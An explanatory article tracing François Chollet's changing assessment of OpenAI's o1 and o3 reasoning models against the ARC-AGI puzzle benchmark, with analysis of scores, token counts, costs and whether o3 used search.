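# François Chollet on OpenAI's o1 and o3, September to December 2024

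## What had Chollet argued about language models before o1?

François Chollet is a French software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a popular library of code for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for machine intelligence. From 2017 onwards he argued that larger neural networks would be more useful but no more intelligent. He later applied this argument to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, and in December it announced a successor, o3. Chollet judged o1 a modest advance and o3 a breakthrough. His earlier claims were more specific than "language models cannot reason", and whether o3 refuted or supported them depends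 on exactly what he had said.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet set out the theory behind this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a long paper he wrote while at Google. He objected to AI researchers measuring progress by skill at particular tasks, such as chess or video games, because a developer can give a system that skill without making it more intelligent, either by coding the solution by hand or by adding training data. If a programmer works out the answer to an IQ-test question and codes it into a program, the result demonstrates only the programmer's intelligence.

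Chollet's illustration is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. For any new situation, the table returns the move stored with the most similar old one. With enough entries it will play the game very well, but it will handle unfamiliar situations no better with a billion entries than with a thousand, because that ability depends only on how it judges similarity. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually close to such a table. He pointed to OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, non-champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

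Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and has experienced into new skills, across some range of tasks. He also distinguished degrees of generalization. Local generalization means handling new cases of a familiar kind, such as an image classifier recognising a cat it has never seen. Broad generalization would let a robot make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones, and Chollet knew of no example outside biology.

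Under this definition, a score alone can't establish intelligence, because one must also know what went into the system, and the makers of commercial language models mostly keep their training data secret. Chollet got around this by writing tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

### The puzzles and the prize

That set of tasks is now known as ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes each task as having two or more demonstration pairs, usually about three. Each pair is an input grid and an output grid, at most 30 cells by 30, with ten possible colours. The solver infers the rule and has two attempts to build the output for a new input. In the invented example below, digits stand for colours and 0 is the background.

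```
      Example 1               Example 2               Test
   in         out          in         out          in        out
2 0 0 0    2 0 0 0      3 0 0 0    3 0 0 0      4 0 0 0       ?
0 0 0 1    0 0 0 2      0 1 0 0    0 3 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 1 0 1    0 1 0 2      0 1 0 0    0 3 0 0      0 1 0 0
0 1 0 1    0 1 0 2      0 1 0 1    0 3 0 1      0 1 0 1
```

In both examples, the taller of the two bars standing on the floor takes the colour of the corner cell. Applying the same rule to the test grid changes its left-hand bar to colour 4. A person sees this in seconds. "The right-hand bar" doesn't work as a rule, because the left-hand bar changes in the second example. "The bar three cells high" fits both examples, but a solver that has settled on it fails the test because the test grid has no such bar.

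The tasks require no language or school learning. They draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, the grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry that a small child already has. *PotARCin* (2026), a later study of the benchmark, explicitly links the tasks to Chollet's definition by treating the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the newly acquired skill.

ARC has 1,000 tasks. The training set has 400 easy tasks and the public evaluation set has 400 harder ones. Both are on the internet, so any model may have been trained on them. Another 100 tasks form the private set, which only ARC's organisers hold. The organisers have never published the last 100, the semi-private set, but they use it to test commercial models over the internet, which sends the questions to the companies' servers, so they could leak.

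On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. The grand prize, $500,000 at launch and later $600,000, required a score of 85% on the private set. Entries ran without internet access on a single, fairly old graphics processor for at most 12 hours, or about seven minutes a task, and winners had to publish their code. A separate leaderboard let people use commercial models and spend up to $10,000, roughly a thousand times the contest's allowance.

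The 85% threshold, which looks like a human average, probably overstates how well people do on the evaluation sets. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes on abstraction in AI, traced it in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* to a New York University study in which online workers averaged about 84% on forty tasks. Those tasks came from the training set, which is easier than the evaluation sets.

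### A store of programs

*How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, which Chollet published in October 2023, describes a trained language model as a database that holds both facts and millions of small programs. This was his explanation for why a model trained on most of the internet fails at puzzles a child can solve. In his account, a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare works like a database query. The phrase "rewrite in the style of" locates a program, which takes the poem and Shakespeare's name as inputs. The store is continuous, so slightly different wording locates a slightly different program, and the model can blend neighbouring programs. Chollet called this only a mental model, and he did not derive it from looking inside a network.

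Chollet restated this view in a thread of 20 October 2024, about five weeks after o1's preview came out. In the thread, as reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he used the word "reasoning" for two activities. One is applying a memorised method, as when a pupil who has learned how to solve ax + b = c does so with any numbers. The other is putting a method together on the spot, as a pupil might who knows only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Chollet wrote that language models can apply memorised methods, though not very reliably, but cannot put new ones together, "at least not on their own". Moving between stored programs gives them some flexibility, but this is still local generalization. He explicitly allowed that a language model inside a search process might adapt to novelty, a qualification that matters a good deal for what came later.

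One reader of the thread asked why the two pupils could not be GPT-4 and some future GPT-6, differing only in degree. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had pressed a similar point in a long interview with Chollet and Knoop, *Francois Chollet*, published on the day the prize launched. He asked whether Google's Gemini 1.5 had acquired a new skill when it learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and dictionary supplied in the prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. That reply is hard to test, and one could give it about almost any success.

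He had better evidence in the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He told Patel that models could manage shifts of three or five, because those are common online, but failed at nine, although the algorithm is the same. Much of his argument rested on one benchmark, ARC. His main reply was that models would do well on it if they could assemble new programs, since the programs it requires are short and simple.

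### Search at the time of answering

He proposed search as the remedy. In program search, or program synthesis, a computer tries out candidate procedures until it finds one that turns every example input into its output. For the bars above, the building blocks of these procedures might include "find the bars", "pick the tallest" and "recolour". Two examples can be enough to find a rule that works in general, whereas a neural network would need thousands. The difficulty is the number of combinations to try. People who used this method on ARC typically had 100 to 200 building blocks, and 150 blocks can form about 76 billion five-step sequences.

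Chollet wanted neural networks to cut that number down. He told Patel that the outer structure would be a search, with one network suggesting the most promising next step and perhaps another judging whether to carry on or backtrack. Chollet and colleagues say he suggested this when he released ARC in 2019 and described it in detail in a talk the following year. A looser version of the idea appears in the first edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. In an extract from May 2017, *The future of deep learning*, he predicted a blend of "geometric" modules for intuition and "algorithmic" modules for reasoning. He gave as an early example the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in which networks guide a hand-written search. The companion extract, *The limitations of deep learning*, has held up less well. In it he argued that deep learning could not do anything that required reasoning, including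 programming, however much data it had, but by 2024 people were using language models to write the programs that his favoured method needed.

All such search is test-time compute, meaning computation done while a system answers a question rather than during training. The third edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, which came out after o3, lists several varieties. A system can search through programs or through chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. It can also adjust its weights to the examples it is given during the test, which is called test-time training. A standard language model in early 2024 did none of these by default. Its weights were frozen, and it answered directly unless the user prompted it to reason in steps.

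### The scores he relied on

Chollet thought the scores before o1 confirmed his argument. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, solved none of the public evaluation tasks, and its 2024 successor, GPT-4o, reached 5% on the semi-private set. In a December 2024 statement that Willison (2024) quotes, he said it had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. This slightly understates the progress, because the two scores come from different sets. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on both sets. Still, scores had risen very little in those four years, even though models had grown enormously.

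| System | Method | Score | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | direct prompt | 0% | public |
| GPT-4o | direct prompt | 5% (9% on public) | semi-private |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | direct prompt | 14% (21% on public) | semi-private |
| Winner of the 2020 contest | brute-force program search | about 20% | private |
| Best single brute-force entry | brute-force program search | 40% | private |
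| All 2020 entries pooled | mostly brute-force program search | 49% | private |
| Greenblatt, using GPT-4o | model-written programs | 43% | semi-private |

The most informative result, in the last row, is from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each task, picked the 12 most promising, and asked the model for some 3,000 corrections to them. He then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that fitted the demonstrations. GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly and 43% with this method. That is close to what Chollet's theory predicts for a system that has a store of useful pieces and a search that assembles them. Mitchell doubted that the method involved any abstraction, and compared it to a chess computer that wins by looking further ahead.

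Her worry applied to the benchmark too. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the 2020 winner relied on brute-force search over a library of hand-made building blocks. Chollet and colleagues later reviewed all the entries to that contest and found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, although no single entry had solved more than about 20%. All the teams had used some form of brute force. The pooled figure is generous, because a real entrant must choose which answers to submit without knowing which are right, but one later entry came close, at 40%. Chollet and his co-authors conceded that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 is not useful for measuring progress towards general intelligence.

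That concession also weakens the case against language models. If blind enumeration solves 40% of the tasks, GPT-4o's score of 5% can hardly mean that it is less intelligent than blind enumeration. The score better supports the narrower claim that a frozen model answering directly lacks an ability that even crude search provides. Any system scoring under about half might have achieved its result through crude search alone.

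### What a high score would have meant

Patel asked what Chollet would conclude if the biggest model of the following year scored 80% on ARC. Chollet doubted that this would happen, and said one would "have to look at how this was achieved". A developer could generate hundreds of millions of ARC-like puzzles and train on them until some overlapped with the hidden test, which he would count as memorisation. He considered it legitimate, however, to give a model a code interpreter. Patel then asked whether such a score would put us on track for AGI (artificial general intelligence, in Chollet's sense a system that learns new skills as efficiently as a human). Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided that the developer had not chosen the training data to anticipate the test. He thought such a solution would probably not itself be AGI, but would be a huge milestone on the way. More generally,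 he would change his mind about language models if he saw a critical mass of cases in which one adapted on the fly to a truly novel task.

These conditions were fairly clear, but they left room for dispute over how much practice on similar puzzles was too much. Chollet had already faced a borderline case. Jack Cole's team had reached about 34% on the private set with a small language model, which it first trained on millions of generated puzzles and then retrained on each test task as it came up. Chollet thought the pre-training made the score less impressive, but he was fascinated by the retraining. Without it, he said, the method scored only 1 or 2%. He described the method as a shallow kind of program search that draws on millions of building blocks, whereas conventional program search makes deep combinations of a few.

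Chollet was gloomier about the industry. He called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" and said OpenAI had set the field back by perhaps five to ten years, by ending the open publication of frontier research and drawing everyone's effort into a single approach. Earlier in the interview, Patel had said that his more optimistic friends did not expect scale alone to be enough either. They expected the labs to add test-time compute and to use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to encourage the lines of reasoning that turned out correct. They thought this would be relatively straightforward and take a couple of years. Chollet called it an empirical question, but his intuition was that it was "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released the preview of o1 three months after the interview.

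## What did he say about o1 and o3, and how did his view change?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, had tested it by the next day. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) is unsigned, so it is evidence of the organisation's view but not necessarily of Chollet's.

### September: memorised reasoning

o1-preview solved 18% of the semi-private tasks, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for GPT-4o. As the set has 100 tasks, its lead over Claude came to four puzzles, and on the public tasks the two were level at 21%. It was also slow, taking 4.2 minutes over an average task where Claude and GPT-4o took about 20 seconds.

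These scores looked odd beside o1's strong results in mathematics and programming contests. ARC Prize's explanation was that OpenAI had trained o1 on large numbers of machine-generated chains of thought, so the model had stored common ways of reasoning much as older models had stored common answers. It would do well on problems that fitted a familiar line of reasoning but struggle when it had to invent one. ARC Prize described this as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", but said o1 was still fitting a curve to its training data. Much of this was guesswork, because OpenAI had disclosed little about the training.

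Elsewhere in the post, ARC Prize wrote more favourably that repeated chain of thought "genuinely unlocks greater generalization". By writing out intermediate steps, a model can combine several memorised procedures and so adapt to some extent to a new task. ARC Prize expected this ability to remain limited, so its doubts about o1 were partly about how far the model could adapt. That depended on how long the model could think, which OpenAI had set.

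ARC Prize used Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o to estimate how much extra thinking might improve a model's score. Each time he multiplied the number of programs the model wrote by the same factor, accuracy rose by about the same amount. At that rate, beating ARC would take more than 100 million programs per task, which ARC Prize considered impractical. The estimate was reasonable for GPT-4o, but a better model would start with a higher score and need less improvement.

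### October: Knoop and Chollet

On 24 October Knoop and Chollet gave an online talk, and four days later they published their notes, each under his own name, as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024). Knoop spoke first and was much warmer about o1. He said its ARC score was modest but called the model "the biggest genuine generalization improvement in a commercial AI model since GPT-2" (2019). He also repeated, almost word for word, ARC Prize's September line about memorising the reasoning, which does not appear in Chollet's half of the talk.

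Chollet included o1 in a list of scores, beside Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as one of the approaches based on language models. He did not exempt it from his general claims about such models. He proposed that their performance "depends purely on task familiarity". One of his examples was a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice counts too. Chollet said that models got this right for common values of N and M but failed when the numbers were unusual.

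He compared a skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect any two places as needed. He thought that solving all the problems language models then had would produce reliable models that generalised well. Building a machine that could produce new models for itself would take "a massive jump" and a change of direction, and AGI was, in his view, a very long way beyond that.

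Chollet expected someone to solve ARC within a few years by using neural networks to guide a program search. Knoop expected the winner to be an outsider, not "a commercial lab training massive models". OpenAI passed the 85% mark eight weeks later, though on the semi-private set and with far more computing power than the contest allowed.

In his thread of 20 October, Chollet allowed that a language model could be used inside a search process, but he did not yet say that o1 worked this way.

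### December: o1 again, then o3

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, transcribed a chart on which it scored 25%, 31% and 32% on the semi-private set at low, medium and high compute. The same chart put o1-preview at 13%, five points below ARC Prize's September figure, so small differences between these scores mean little. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reproduces a list by Knoop that adds about 50% for o1 Pro, a more expensive version. That was close to the best result then on the public leaderboard, where ARC Prize listed Jeremy Berman's entry at 53.6%.

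Around this time Chollet began to speak of o1 differently. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed him at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held each December, and released the recording on 9 January 2025. Its makers noted that he already knew the o3 result at the time but could not mention it. Their chapter headings for the discussion of o1 refer to search and to "Natural Language Program Generation". Another remark from December is known only secondhand, from *o3 solves AIME, GPQA, Codeforces, makes 11 years of progress in ARC-AGI*, an AI News digest of online discussions. According to the digest, Chollet thought calling o1 purely a language model was as misleading as calling AlphaGo merely a convnet, the type of neural network that AlphaGo's search relied on.

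Chollet grouped o1 with language models in October, but no longer did by December. He already knew o3's score by the time of the interview, so it's hard to say how much o1's results alone would have changed his view.

OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream on 20 December, in which Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize presented the score. ARC Prize published Chollet's analysis, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the same morning. ARC Prize had tested an early version, o3-preview, which had been trained on part of the public training set. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize used two settings, one with six sampled attempts at each task and one with 1,024. The larger number raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5% on the semi-private tasks and from 82.8% to 91.5% on the 400 public tasks.

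| Model | First reported | Semi-private score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | before o1 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | before o1 | 14% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | September | 9.5% (8% on the December chart) | 3.0 |
| o1-preview | September | 18% (13% on the December chart) | 4.2 |
| o1, low to high | December | 25% to 32% | not given |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December | 75.7% | 1.3 |
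| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December | 87.5% | 13.8 |

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to novelty. He repeated that older language models could not combine their stored programs into new ones. He then said, "The o series of models fixes that," which covers o1 as well as o3.

He also argued that OpenAI could not have got this result by putting more computation into GPT-4. Years of larger models had barely raised the ARC score, he reasoned, so the gain had to come from a new design. As he put it, "architecture is everything". The scores support his view that a larger model of the old kind, trained on more text, would not have been enough, but they don't show what was new. Chollet thought the model ran a search while answering. OpenAI's staff described a language model with more reinforcement learning, which would not be much of a change in architecture.

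Chollet also did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy tasks, and early trials suggested that it would struggle badly with ARC-AGI-2. He proposed that AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He was not adding a condition to deny OpenAI the prize, since he had told Patel in June that a high score would probably not amount to AGI. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *o3, Oh My*, a newsletter's round-up of reactions, agreed that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear about this.

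### What the test cost

Chollet said that ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 for each task they solved. o3-preview cost more, but OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. ARC Prize has since revised its cost estimates twice.

ARC Prize at first put the cost of the six-sample run on the 400 public tasks at $6,677, or about $17 a task, as Willison recorded that day. The semi-private tasks cost about $20 each. ARC Prize gave no cost for the 1,024-sample run, saying only that it used about 172 times as much computation. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 to get $1.15 million for the public set. ARC Prize recalculated the costs in March 2025 using the price of o1-pro, and again in December 2025 using the price of o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

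The second revision seems to have missed one row of the current table. That row lists $167 per public task for the six-sample run, but at the o3-pro price it would be about $22. The $167 figure implies that the March price was about $600 per million tokens, and the middle line below is based on that price.

| Estimate | Per semi-private task, 6 samples | Per semi-private task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
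| December 2024 | about $20 | withheld |
| March 2025 (implied) | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

The revisions matter for o3's place on the public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 for all 500 tasks. At the original prices, the six-sample run cost less than the limit. It would have cost about $87,000 at the March prices and about $11,600 at the latest prices. Chollet expected costs to fall so quickly that such models would compete with human workers "within a fairly short timeline".

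### Revision or vindication?

In December, Chollet had new scores but little new knowledge of how the models worked, and he wrote that the specifics of o3 were a matter for speculation. In September, ARC Prize had taken o1's low score as a sign that it was reusing familiar reasoning. Chollet now took o3's high score as a sign that it was composing new programs. Both interpretations are plausible, but both are inferences about what happens inside a model from how many puzzles it solves.

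If o3 is o1 with more of the same training, then o1 could already recombine what it knew, at least weakly, and Chollet was wrong in October to treat it like any other language model. If o3 does something that o1 could not, then he gave "the o series" too much credit in December. The first possibility is more likely, because the full o1 and o1 Pro scored between o1-preview and o3, and because ARC Prize remarked in September that chain of thought improves generalization. So Chollet revised his view of o1 without drawing attention to the change.

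Some readers complained at the time that Chollet had not admitted he was wrong. They thought a language model had done what he said language models could not do, and that he had responded by calling it a different kind of system. They added that the label hardly matters to someone deciding how seriously to take o3.

The best defence of Chollet is that he had named search as the exception in advance. Spending more computation on each answer differs from training a larger model, even if people call both "scaling". He also acknowledged that o3 was not quite what he had proposed, because it wrote its programs in ordinary language and so could not run them to check them.

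That defence applies to what he thought was missing, but not to how hard he thought it would be to add. He had told Patel in June that adding it was the hard and unobvious part, and OpenAI announced o3 six months later. His October forecast of a few years was also too long, at least for the score.

Chollet concluded from o3 that "Further progress is about new ideas." He had a stake in that conclusion, since he was leaving Google to work on program synthesis. Melanie Mitchell interpreted the year's results differently. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she suggested that one might call them "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued for relying on training data and computation instead of building knowledge into a system.

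On 6 January 2025, in a post that Willison reproduces, Chollet wrote that people did not appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. He said that a system that failed it had almost no ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. Passing showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve kinds of problem the system was not prepared for, but "rather little about how intelligent your system is". In October he had said that language models could not adapt to the slightest novelty, so even this limited credit is a large change if o3 counts as a language model.

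The month before, Chollet and colleagues had described ARC-AGI as the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world. The two statements are compatible, because a very basic test is important as long as every system fails it. The claim about passing is harder to reconcile with another result in his December analysis, where a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries reached 81% on the private set, four points short of the prize threshold. Some of the contest's methods retrained themselves on each new task, so Chollet could credit them with a little fluid intelligence too. But if a collection of specialised puzzle-solvers has it, "non-zero" is a low bar. Evidence that o3 is more than a puzzle-solver has to come from its performance on other tasks.

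## Was o3 searching, or was it one language model sampled many times?

Chollet attributed o3's score to a search that the model ran while answering. If he was right, o3 was close to the system he had recommended since 2019. Alternatively, o3 may have been an ordinary language model that OpenAI had trained differently and run many times.

### Chollet's hypothesis

Chollet suggested that o3 builds a new program for each puzzle by combining small ones stored in its language model, and that it writes this program in ordinary language, as a chain of thought. For the puzzle with the coloured bars, the program might be "find the bars on the floor, pick the tallest, give it the colour of the corner cell". The model then follows these instructions to fill in the grid.

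The first program will often be wrong, so the model has to look through many. In his analysis for ARC Prize, Chollet suggested that it did this "in a fashion perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search". AlphaZero, from Google's AI lab DeepMind, plays chess and Go by looking ahead through a branching tree of moves. Its neural network proposes likely moves and estimates who is winning, so it can concentrate on promising branches. In o3, the base language model would propose steps of reasoning, and "some kind of evaluator model" would presumably score them. Chollet thought this search explained why a single puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens.

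Chollet introduced all this with the words "we can only speculate", but by the end of the same article he stated as fact that o3 works by a program search guided by a language model.

Chollet also thought o3 fell short of the program search he favoured. Since a computer can't run a chain of thought on a puzzle's examples, another model has to judge it, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. He believed o3 depended on reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

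### The simpler account

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said the o models were still "just" language models, to which OpenAI had added true reinforcement learning of the kind used to train AlphaGo. This training uses problems whose answers a computer can check, and McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of it.

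Both men were comparing o3 to DeepMind's game-playing programs, but McAleese was talking about how those programs learned and Chollet about how they searched. AlphaGo learned by trial and reward before a match and searched through possible moves during it.

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on the day OpenAI announced o3 that nothing about it required a tree search. He had earlier proposed that o1 used search, and he wrote in a comment thread that many people at OpenAI gave him "a nod of approval" after he withdrew that theory. Those people knew how o1 worked, but their reported approval is only weak evidence that it did not use search.

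Lambert's main argument was about the length of o3's output. The larger ARC run seemed to cost about $5,000 a task, which would buy some 80 million tokens at o1's price of $60 per million. No model of the time could write that much in one go, so many readers concluded that o3 must be building a search tree. One participant in *o3*, an online discussion from December 2024, said it "definitely" did so for this reason, then added a correction after hearing that it might have written a thousand separate answers. Lambert divided the 80 million tokens by the 1,024 samples and got about 78,000 tokens each, which one model could write in one go.

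### What the token counts show

ARC Prize also published the number of tokens, so the sum doesn't depend on a guess about prices. For the semi-private tasks it goes:

33,500,000 ÷ (100 tasks × 6 samples) ≈ 55,800 tokens per sample

5,700,000,000 ÷ (100 tasks × 1,024 samples) ≈ 55,700 tokens per sample

| Task set | Samples per task | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
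| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 6 | 111 million | 46,250 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

On the semi-private set, the samples were equally long at both compute settings, so the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. This is what we would expect from independent sampling. One large tree search per task could produce the same figures, but only by coincidence. A small search of fixed size inside each sample would also fit these figures.

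On the public set, however, the average sample in the larger run works out to only half as long as in the smaller run. If the samples were in fact the same length, 9.5 billion tokens would cover about 514 samples per task, very close to half of 1,024. Perhaps OpenAI drew only 512 samples for each public task, but that is a guess, and ARC Prize lists 1,024.

The timing is also harder to explain if o3 was one language model sampled many times. ARC Prize recorded 1.3 minutes per semi-private task in the six-sample run. If the six samples ran in parallel, each was generated at about 700 tokens a second, much faster than large commercial models usually ran in 2024. Parallel branches within each sample would explain the speed, but so would running many tasks at once and dividing the total time by the number of tasks.

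The 1,024 samples can't explain most of the improvement. As another participant in *o3* pointed out, with six samples o3-preview was already far ahead of o1.

### From many answers to one

ARC Prize did not report how OpenAI chose an answer from the samples. Lambert inferred that OpenAI used majority voting, as it had with o1. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a puzzle 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time. With six samples, the wrong answer will often win or tie. With 1,024, the right answer should get about 307 votes to the wrong answer's 205, and will almost never lose. Voting can therefore raise a score without any model judging the reasoning, as long as the right answer is already the most common.

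*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reports that the model averaged 74% on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one sample per problem. Voting among 64 samples raised this to 83%, and picking from 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. So OpenAI had an evaluator, as Chollet had presumed, at least for finished answers. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the evaluator also steered the model midway through a chain of thought, as a tree search would require.

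The fullest later disclosure is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025). It describes o1 as a large language model trained with reinforcement learning, and compares two ways of tackling the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With a specialised version of o1, OpenAI's engineers drew 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. This scored 213 points, against an average of 156 for 50 programs picked at random. With o3, they drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. This scored about 396, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360.

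OpenAI's explanation was that o3 had learned to do much of the checking itself. It would often write a slow but simple program, run it, and compare its output with that of a faster program. Chollet's objection that o3 couldn't test its programs by running them therefore doesn't hold for coding problems, where it had the tools to do so. ARC Prize didn't mention such tools in its account of the puzzle test, and OpenAI's paper doesn't cover ARC. The paper is good evidence that o3 could do very well without a hand-built tree search, but it doesn't show what OpenAI ran in December.

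The answer also depends on what counts as search. OpenAI said o1 learns to try a different approach when the current one isn't working, within a single chain of thought. A person who tries one rule on a puzzle, sees it fail and tries another is searching in the ordinary sense. If that counts as search, Chollet was right about o3, but o1 searched too. If search requires a separate procedure that keeps several branches open and scores them, there is no public evidence that o3 used one.

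### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave outsiders a working example to study. It released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, and explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it had trained them. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each for a correct result and for keeping to a set format, and ignored the quality of the reasoning in between. The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

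advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

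During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. (These figures come from the revised paper; ARC Prize reported 71% for a single answer in January.) Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and go back over mistakes, although DeepSeek had not shown it how.

DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, and dropped it. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, and the researchers struggled to train a model to judge half-finished answers. They found that tree search could help an already trained model answer questions, but they had trouble getting a model to keep improving by learning from its own searches. So DeepSeek's failure doesn't rule out that OpenAI put a tree search around o3.

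On the semi-private ARC tasks, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 15.8%, compared with the 20.5% that ARC Prize then listed for o1 at its lowest setting. DeepSeek had thus shown that a model can achieve most of o1's score without tree search, but o3-preview scored much higher, at 75.7%.

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) labels o1 and both DeepSeek models "no search" and o3-preview "search + sampling". Knoop evidently wrote it, since the author mentions talking to Zapier's customers. The article describes its account of OpenAI's models as speculation. That account also fits poorly with Chollet's December analysis, which credited the whole o series with the ability to recombine programs and attributed that ability to search. Under Knoop's labels, o1 recombined programs without search, if it could do so at all.

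Knoop thought R1-Zero mattered more than R1 because it had learned to reason without human labels. He concluded that a model doesn't need such labels in fields where a computer can check the answers, though it may still need them to reason well elsewhere. He expected a larger version of R1-Zero to beat ARC-AGI-1 without human labels. This weakens Chollet's claim that such systems depend on expert-labelled reasoning.

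R1-Zero had not learned entirely from scratch, however. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web data used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this mattered, DeepSeek applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1. That model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally tuned version, a much smaller gain than R1-Zero's.

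### Is a reasoning model a language model?

Salvatore Sanfilippo, an Italian programmer who blogs as antirez, thought R1 had settled the question. R1 predicts one token after another, like any other language model, and has no separate part for symbolic reasoning. He expected the same to be true of o1 and o3. He thought people who had called language models a dead end were now saying the new systems were "not just LLMs" to look less wrong. He didn't name anyone, but the description fits Chollet's response to o3.

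Sanfilippo was right about the facts of R1. If o3 is the same kind of system, Chollet's broad claim that language models can't put new methods together is false. The claim that "architecture is everything" also looks weak, since only the training and the amount of text the model wrote before answering had changed.

His narrower claim, that a model which answers straight away won't adapt to new problems however large it gets, has held up better. In 2025, The Decoder reported Chollet's observation that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on ARC. As he would have expected, o1 did much better when it produced more output. By ARC Prize's January figures, its score rose from 20.5% to 35% as its average output rose from 7,000 to 22,000 tokens a task.

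By then Chollet was using a wider term, "test-time adaptation", for any method that lets a model change its own state to suit a new task. According to The Decoder, this included both program synthesis and writing new chains of thought. A chain of thought doesn't alter the model's weights, but each token depends on the text before it, so the model's state does change in a sense. By that definition, almost any model that reasons in writing is adapting, including many that did badly on ARC. The term distinguishes o3 from GPT-4o, which answered directly, but it does little to explain why o3 did so much better than o1.

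### Scale or new ideas?

Chollet credited the progress to new ideas, and on 15 January 2025 he said again that it was not about scale. On the same day, he and Knoop launched Ndea, a laboratory that treats program synthesis and deep learning as equally important, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

OpenAI's own figures make this hard to accept for the step from o1 to o3. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found from a graph in OpenAI's launch of the finished o3 that OpenAI had trained it with ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch thought the graph almost certainly covered only the reasoning training. The figure for o3-preview may differ from that for the released model. Epoch also cautioned that better data or algorithms might account for most of the progress.

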